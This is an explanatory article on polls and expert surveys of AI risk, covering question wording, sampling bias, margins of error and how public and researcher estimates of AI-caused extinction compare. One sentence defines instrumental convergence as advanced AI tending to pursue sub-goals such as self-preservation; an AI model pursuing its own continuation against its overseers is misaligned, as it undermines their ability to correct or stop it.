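# Public and expert worry about AI risk, and how far the polls can be trusted

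## What polls and expert surveys of AI risk measure

Polling firms, universities and campaign groups ask samples of the general public how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI) and what they fear from it. A smaller number of research groups survey people who work on AI, often asking them for forecasts. Both kinds of survey have become more common since 2023, and journalists and campaigners often cite them side by side, especially on extinction risk, the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

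Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparably bad was about 5% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). On a quick reading, these results seem to clash, with the public frightened and the experts fairly calm.

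The two figures have different units, though. The 73% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability, the median of the researchers' estimates. The researchers look more worried when their answers are also expressed as a share of people, since between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave the outcome at least a 10% chance. The surveys also asked about different outcomes. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much weaker than ending it. The researchers estimated the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive without control over their fate. The surveys were also taken nearly three years apart.

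### Four kinds of question

Most survey questions about AI risk ask how people feel about AI in general, how concerned they are about a specific outcome, how likely they think that outcome is, or whether they support a policy. One person's answers to all four kinds of question can seem inconsistent even when they are compatible.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks the standard question on general feeling, which is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 52% now choose "more concerned", 9% choose "more excited", and 37% are equally concerned and excited. The question doesn't name an outcome, so a teacher tired of machine-written essays and a man who expects human extinction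 would both choose "more concerned".

Some questions are narrower and ask about a specific outcome. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov 2023). YouGov has kept asking, and a later poll found more concern than in March 2025. Because the wording is identical, the trend is informative even where the level of concern is hard to interpret.

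A pollster can ask people to give a probability as a number, as Grace and colleagues did, or to choose from words such as "likely". Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

Policy questions measure worry about extinction less directly than they seem to. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, even if that meant slower development. People can want such standards because they worry about fraud or distrust the companies, without thinking about extinction.

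In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran an online poll with separate questions on worry, extinction within 10 and 50 years, regulation, and a pause in research, so an analyst can see how each person's answers relate. Most headlines rest on one question, and commentators then treat the result as if it answered a different kind of question. For example, Roser describes Quinnipiac's 73% as people who "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. That is defensible if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but many readers will take it to mean more.

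### What "concerned" can mean

Respondents can read "How concerned are you that AI will end the human race?" as a question about how likely that outcome is or about how bad it would be. Most respondents probably combine the two, and pollsters cannot tell afterwards how much each contributed to an answer.

A woman who puts the chance at 5%, the researchers' median, might truthfully tell an interviewer that she is "very concerned", because a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies, her children included, appals her. Asked whether she thinks it likely, she would say no, because she thinks it 95% likely not to happen. In a poll of a thousand people who all think as she does, 100% would be very concerned, 0% would think it likely, and the median estimate would be 5%. An editor could write three incompatible headlines from these results, even though everyone polled holds the same opinion.

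A person's stated concern doesn't show how likely they think an AI disaster is. Two people may both put the chance at 5%, but one may be worried while the other feels that he can do nothing about it and tells the interviewer that he is not so concerned.

Real polls show the kind of gap we would expect from this example. In one, 73% were concerned, while in another, 27% answered "likely". Some of the gap may come from other differences between the polls, since Quinnipiac polled all adults and Jain's figure covers registered voters a few months earlier. But the gap is large and in the expected direction.

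AI researchers' answers to this kind of question are ambiguous in the same way. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. The paper acknowledges that a scenario might earn that rating because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the data cannot separate these reasons.

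A YouGov poll from April 2023 also gives direct evidence that stated concern does not behave like a probability. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Concern was higher for several specific causes, including AI, even though YouGov had screened out people who found the cause implausible. But extinction by AI cannot be more probable than extinction from all causes combined. YouGov calls this an instance of the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a specific case as more likely than the general case that contains it. Another reading is that a named cause gives people something to picture, and they report how the picture makes them feel.

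Surveys can solve this problem by asking about probability and severity separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study that did this, with a panel of 272 experts answering in repeated rounds. The experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks, and also rated their overall concern.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

A poll's results depend on who answers it as well as on its wording. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, so nearly everyone in the population has some chance of being selected. Quinnipiac dials randomly generated phone numbers, while Pew recruits a standing panel by mail from random home addresses and surveys its members. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up to take online surveys, often after seeing a banner ad or a social media post. They usually earn a small reward for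 each survey.

Pollsters of both kinds then weight the answers. If under-30s make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent counts double. Weighting can correct the mix of ages, education levels and party loyalties, but not differences that nobody measured. If people who join online panels follow AI news more closely than others of the same age and schooling, the weighted results will still overrepresent people who follow AI news closely.

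The word "representative" doesn't reliably show which method a pollster used. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers containing public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but they used the term inconsistently.

*How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) describes the margin of error as the range within which the true answer likely falls. For a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). That is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and about 1.5 for 4,000. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat.

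That formula covers only the error that comes from random sampling. Brewminate's guide to American election polls lists what it omits: people who do not respond, people the sample could never reach, and mismeasurement, which includes bad questions. The guide puts the average error of a poll estimate closer to 6 points than 3. If we treat YouGov's 20,810 respondents as a random sample, the formula gives a margin of 0.7 points. But each respondent still had to decide what "concerned" meant, and a larger sample would not remove that ambiguity.

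The choice of sample can badly distort a poll's results, as a question unrelated to AI showed. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) attributes the poll to The Economist and YouGov and says it made international news. The following month, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 adults on its randomly recruited panel the same question, with the same wording and format. Its *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of those under 30 agreed.

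Pew attributes the difference to "bogus respondents", who click through a survey for the reward and may lie about their age to qualify. In an earlier experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew also disliked the wording of the Holocaust question, because people who are unsure or confused tend to say "agree". But both surveys used the same wording, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

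In AI polls, careless answers distort rare opinions more than common ones. If a tenth of respondents agree with everything, an opinion that 3% truly hold appears at about 13%, more than four times its real size, while one that 70% hold appears at 73%. Careless clicking could therefore seriously inflate a small group, such as people who say they are certain that AI will kill everyone, but it could hardly produce a large majority. Pew itself acknowledges that opt-in polls can perform about as well as traditional ones for some purposes, including election polling.

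A randomly selected sample can still be biased, because the people selected can decline to take part. Non-response bias occurs when the people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its researcher survey distinguishes people who never take part from participants who skip particular questions. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, so the estimates would have been too high if worried researchers had been more likely to reply. To guard against this, the invitation described the topic in general terms, as the future of AI progress, and did not mention risk.

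Survey results can shift greatly when respondents select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on the subject, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event began, their median answer was already in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The new wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but most of it surely reflects who chose to attend.

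### Who counts as an expert

No register of AI experts exists, so whoever runs a survey has to decide who counts as one. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. These researchers know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Industry staff see systems that outsiders do not, but their employers have money at stake. Safety specialists have probably read the most about catastrophic risk, but many of them chose the field because the risk already worried them. Some studies collect estimates from forecasters, including superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) reports that the mean estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the forecasting platform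 Metaculus was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points of that.

Two surveys of "AI experts" could disagree sharply just because one included more safety researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 graduate students, researchers and engineers whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The safety researchers' average is weak evidence, because at most about ten of them took part and most came from a fellowship programme to which Field also belonged.

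Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Field concludes that anyone explaining AI safety should start with the basic concepts. But the correlation is equally consistent with the reverse explanation, that people who find the danger plausible read about it and the rest see no reason to.

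### Leading questions, framing effects and push polls

A leading question pushes respondents towards one answer through its wording or its preamble. For example, "Many scientists warn that AI could escape human control. Do you favour stricter rules?" pushes them towards yes. A preamble about AI helping to find cures for cancer would push them towards no.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it is about, whether or not the asker means to persuade. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years would pass before machines had an even chance of being able to outperform humans at every task, and the combined answer was 17 years. They gave other researchers fixed dates and asked how likely this was by each one. Those answers implied 34 years, even though neither question obviously pushes people towards an earlier or later date.

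"Push poll" is the harshest charge in disputes over AI polls, and people use the term in two senses. AAPOR (2022), the professional association of American pollsters, defines the strict sense as political telemarketing disguised as a survey, in which callers pose as researchers to spread damaging claims to large numbers of voters. Typical signs are a few questions, all slanted the same way, about one candidate or issue, thousands of calls, no random sample, and a sponsor whose name is missing or false. Pollsters settled on this meaning in the 1990s, and the Democratic pollster Mark Mellman complained to Roll Call (2017) about people who make up their own definitions.

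Critics in arguments about AI usually use "push poll" loosely, to mean a survey built on leading questions. Few such surveys would meet AAPOR's definition. A campaign group that interviews a thousand people, asks about several topics and records their age and education is doing something closer to message testing, in which a campaign tries out arguments to learn which ones work. AAPOR accepts message testing, even in language as strong as an advertisement's, if the statements are not false or misleading and the interviewer treats respondents fairly. But a message test measures how people respond after hearing the sponsor's arguments, so it is misleading to publish the result as what the public thinks about AI.

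## What representative polls of the public find

In all five of the American probability-sample polls from 2026 that Roser gathered, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The polls came from Pew, Quinnipiac, Gallup with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (October 2026).

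| Poll | Month and sample | Question, shortened | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June, 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | May, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July, 1,320 adults | Will AI's impact on the U.S. over ten years be positive or negative? | 39% | 35% | 18% |
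| Quinnipiac | March, 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October, 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | not offered | 42% |

### What a middle answer does

Pew, Gallup and Annenberg let people answer that the good and the bad are about equal, and at least a third did so in each poll. Quinnipiac did not offer that option, and 34% of its respondents said AI does more good than harm, compared with 9% of Gallup's. The share who said AI does more harm than good was also higher in Quinnipiac's poll, but by a smaller margin of 16 points.

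If the Gallup and Quinnipiac samples held the same opinions, about half of the people who chose Gallup's middle answer would lean towards "more good" when pressed, just under a third would lean towards "more harm", and the rest would decline to choose. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about AI in general and Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, but it suggests that people in the middle are friendlier to AI than the headline ratios imply. Pew's ratio of nearly six to one makes Americans sound more hostile than the ABC poll's ratio of about 1.4 to one, though both accurately report what people answered.

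Pollsters can also ask about the two feelings separately. In March, Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. The 80% is compatible with Pew's much lower 52%, which includes only people who were more concerned than excited. Adding those who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited brings the total to 89%.

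Overall ratings of AI also combine very different expectations for different areas. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% bad. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a good effect and 69% a bad one. People also rate AI more favorably when asked about its effect on their own lives. WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a reprint of the ABC News story on the October poll, reports that 50% called AI good for them personally and 49% called it bad. But strong views of its effect on society were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

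Roser's title slightly overstates the case in claiming that Americans are more negative than positive "no matter how you ask". In December 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and they split almost evenly, 41% to 40%. Five months earlier, "good" had led by 20 points. Naming a familiar product probably makes people think more of what they use it for and less of layoffs or surveillance. The poll came before most of the 2026 surveys, so it doesn't show how voters would answer now.

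### Extinction

Wording matters even more when the subject is extinction. In September 2026, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. Quinnipiac released its poll the same month, and the October ABC poll included extinction in a list of possible dangers. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March, covers a question that did not mention AI.

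| Poll | What the pollster asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC, in WOND Radio, October | How great is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high |
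| YouGov, March | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 14% very, 26% somewhat |

Quinnipiac's 73% uses the lowest threshold, since it includes people who were only somewhat concerned about a potential threat. In the Politico poll, 63% rated the risk as at least moderate, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. The ABC figure excludes everyone who saw the risk as less than "high".

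The results of the three polls that named AI are much closer for strong answers. In the Quinnipiac poll 38% were very concerned, in the Politico poll 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and in the ABC poll 33% called it high. So roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and the headline figures differ mainly because some pollsters add milder answers to that third. In the poll Jain reports, a slightly smaller share, 27% of registered voters, called extinction likely.

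YouGov's March result fits this pattern less well, since only 14% were very concerned. Its question used stronger wording, asking about a technology that "will" end the human race, and was asked six months before the wave of warnings from AI company leaders in September. Both the wording and the timing may have contributed to the difference.

In the Politico poll, 17% chose "almost certain", while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The 17% figure may overstate how many people expect AI to wipe everyone out. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes this group as almost certain that AI "could" do so, and someone can be almost certain that a thing could happen without expecting it to. Careless clicking may also have inflated the share who chose such an extreme answer.

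Even people who worry about extinction may worry more about other AI risks. In the October poll, WOND Radio reports, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, and 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Extinction came last among the dangers WOND lists. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though "harm" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

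Most Americans also want AI development to go more slowly. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. Support for a full stop depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico's poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Some of the people who back a pause in a two-way question would probably accept a slowdown instead.

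### How opinion has changed

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these shares of Americans who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
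| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. The overall share has barely moved since then because age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

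Other pollsters found that worry fell and then rose again. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A journalist could therefore report a sharp rise or almost no change, depending on whether they compared 2026 with 2025 or 2023. As worry fell, trust in businesses rose. Bentley-Gallup (2025) found that 31% had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, up 10 points from 2023. By 2026 that share had fallen to 27%.

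Americans' answers to YouGov's repeated question on whether AI will end the human race followed a similar course. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by late 2024, then rose again. Voters polled by Napolitan also went from evenly split in June 2023 to much more favourable in July 2025, then back to evenly split that December. It isn't obvious why Pew found no comparable dip.

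The latest rise in negative views of AI appears in answers to some poll questions but not others. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good than harm fell by four points, and the share with no opinion fell by seven. If few people changed sides, most of the new pessimists previously had no opinion.

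Over almost the same period, YouGov found no change in how many people felt worried. It asked Americans to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. In March 2025, 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% ticked "concerned" (YouGov, 2025), and both figures were the same a year later (YouGov, 2026). The share who ticked "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%. People may have become more willing to pass judgement on AI without feeling more anxious about it.

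The warnings of September 2026 did not change the public's judgement of AI much. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

Annenberg's data show how individual views changed, because 1,241 people answered both its spring and its summer survey in 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within sampling error. But opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months.

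Individual answers were less stable than the totals. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers to Annenberg about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. So people have a real leaning, but a fair number of them gave a different answer a few months later.

### Who worries

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be worried about AI, a reversal from a few years ago. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% and 51%. Roser reports that in 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned.

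The change is larger for concern about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his supporters may be following his lead. That can be only part of the explanation, because Republicans and Democrats had already become equally worried in 2025, and Democrats were more worried by June 2026, months before the September dispute over slowing AI down.

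Most Republicans are worried about AI to some degree, but the gap between them and Democrats is widest when polls measure strong concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a difference of 21 points. When people who were somewhat concerned are included, the gap shrinks to 11 points, 89% against 78%. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, however, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to choose the most extreme answer, "almost certain".

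Women are more pessimistic than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Households earning over $200,000 were the only income group in which more people expected good (52%) than harm (41%), though few of the poll's 1,397 respondents were in that group.

Young adults are the most likely to say AI is harmful, but older people are at least as likely to say they are concerned about it. In the October ABC poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Gallup found that 47% of under-30s thought AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Yet in Pew's survey the over-65s were at least as concerned as the youngest adults, and Quinnipiac found that 35% of Generation Z and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned. Older people may be uneasy about AI but less sure that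 it does harm.

Worry about AI also has no simple relationship to familiarity with it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. But in Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, though claiming to know a lot about AI is different from using it often. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it, and neither poll shows which.

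### Other countries

Americans seem to be more worried about AI in general than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about it (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs is more widely shared. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert 2026) covers a Pew survey of 37 countries, which also found pessimism about economic inequality. In the United States, 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect more.

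Worry about AI has recently grown in Britain, as it has among American liberals and young adults, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. YouGov published that finding in September 2026, during a week of prominent warnings about AI, so some of the increase may be a temporary reaction to the news.

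## What experts say, and what happens when both groups get the same question

In 2024 Pew asked the American public and AI experts many of the same questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 5,410 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel and 1,013 experts living in the United States. When asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 51% of the public were more concerned than excited and 11% were more excited than concerned. Among the experts, 15% were more concerned and 47% were more excited. The remaining 38% of each group felt both equally.

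### How Pew found its experts

Pew listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included research conferences such as NeurIPS, trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and meetings on ethics and government. Of the 8,377 people on the list, 12% completed the survey. Pew did not weight the answers, and it warns that they represent only the experts who replied. Two in five respondents were students, and about two-thirds worked at a college or university.

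Three-quarters of the experts were men, who were much more hopeful than the female experts. Among the male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the female experts. But the large share of men cannot explain the gap between experts and the public, because even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general population, only 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

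Career choice probably explains some of the gap. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the experts are judging the industry they work in. She agreed with the host that people who expected AI to do harm might have stayed out of the industry or left it. She also stressed how many members of the public had not made up their minds, and likened them to undecided voters. When Pew asked whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally, 33% of the public were unsure, compared with 9% of experts.

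### Where the public and the experts agree

The experts were much less worried than the public about jobs. They were about as worried about several other harms, and slightly more pessimistic about elections and news.

| Pew, 2024 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
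| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Expect AI to harm elections | 50% | 61% |
| Expect AI to harm the news people get | 51% | 56% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
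| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts differed from the public most in how much good they expected from AI. For example, 84% of experts and 44% of the public thought it would improve medical care, and 73% of experts and 23% of the public thought it would improve how people do their jobs. Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement, so an expert could share many of the public's fears and still choose "more excited". The 36-point gap in concern therefore overstates how much the two groups disagree about the dangers.

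Experts at colleges and universities were more likely than those in private business to have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (60% versus 39%).

Pew asked both groups how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years, which was the closest it came to asking about extinction. Among the public, 35% said extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of the experts. Including those who said "somewhat likely" raises the figures to 67% and 50%. Pew did not define "major harm", so one person may have pictured a wave of fraud and another a war.

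### What AI researchers say about extinction

The AI Impacts survey of October 2023 did ask about extinction. Nearly all of its 2,778 participants estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, on the assumption that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. They also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report these results:

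| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform humans | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

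The means are two to three times as high as the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If nine researchers answer 5% and a tenth answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show how many are seriously alarmed.

The highest estimates came from the question about losing control of AI, although that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The two means differ by about 3 points, which is too much for chance to explain. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but as a group they committed the conjunction fallacy, as YouGov's respondents had.

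### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some require researchers to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. The question on extremely bad outcomes does include that assumption, but the three questions about extinction do not, and their medians were as high or higher.

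Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objects that the questions don't specify how extinction would happen. I think these criticisms count more against treating 5% as a measure of the danger than against treating it as a measure of opinion. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, largely accepts that distinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she calls the numbers rough estimates and says they are useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

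Another criticism is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, yet their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject.

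This reply deals with alarmed researchers who were keen to take part, but not with sceptics who, like Dietterich, refused. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. Since 85% of those invited did not respond, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents think like the participants, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. According to the FAQ, that is still 5%, so it would take a much larger boycott to lower the median.

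A low response rate does not by itself show that a survey is biased. Pew's public panel has a cumulative response rate of 3%, after accounting for people who declined to join or later dropped out. The larger survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts has done more than most to check whether its respondents were typical. It found, for instance, that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond but gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have pulled the overall estimate down.

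The choice of conferences may also affect the estimates. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Pew included both but did not ask about extinction, so its survey cannot show whether researchers who attend them would give lower estimates.

The AI Impacts results are also three years old. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but still listed the new results as "coming soon" in an FAQ written around October 2025, when the 2023 results appeared in a journal.

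In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the researchers asked said people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median risk estimate was 25%, several times the figure from AI Impacts. We would expect a high estimate from people who work on the danger, whether or not they are right.

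Researchers outside the safety field also disagree. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Nearly two-thirds disagreed, even though "plausible" is a low bar. However, the survey came before ChatGPT, and many of them may have changed their minds. In a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, the median chance given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and the median was 5% both times.

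The Delphi study of 272 experts cannot be placed on this scale because its panel rated 24 separate risks. Experts have no single view of extinction risk to compare with the public's, and a writer can find a survey that makes them sound either calm or frightened.

### When the public gives probabilities

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, allows a fairer comparison because specialists, superforecasters and members of the public all estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts, 2% among 912 college graduates from the general public, and 0.38% among superforecasters.

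On this question, the public was no more worried than the experts. The difference between 2% and 3% means little, since Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median. Only the superforecasters differed much, with a median about an eighth of the experts'. The sample of graduates leaves out most American adults, who may have answered differently.

The organisers then asked the same public sample again in a different format. They first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), that a person dies from lightning (1 in 300,000), and that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). People then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median answer for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

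The new format cut the typical graduate's estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. Taken literally, the first answer means extinction is about as likely as drawing one particular card from a pack, and the second means it is a third as likely as a given baby growing up to be president.

Anchoring, the tendency for people's answers to drift towards numbers they have just seen, could explain much of this. Several of the examples were extremely small probabilities, and people may have picked a number in the same range. But asking for a percentage can also anchor answers, because it invites whole numbers between 0 and 100, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2%. The examples may also have reminded people how small a probability can be. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time,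 so it cannot separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to show some people the same examples as percentages, and give others the "1 in X" format with more ordinary examples.

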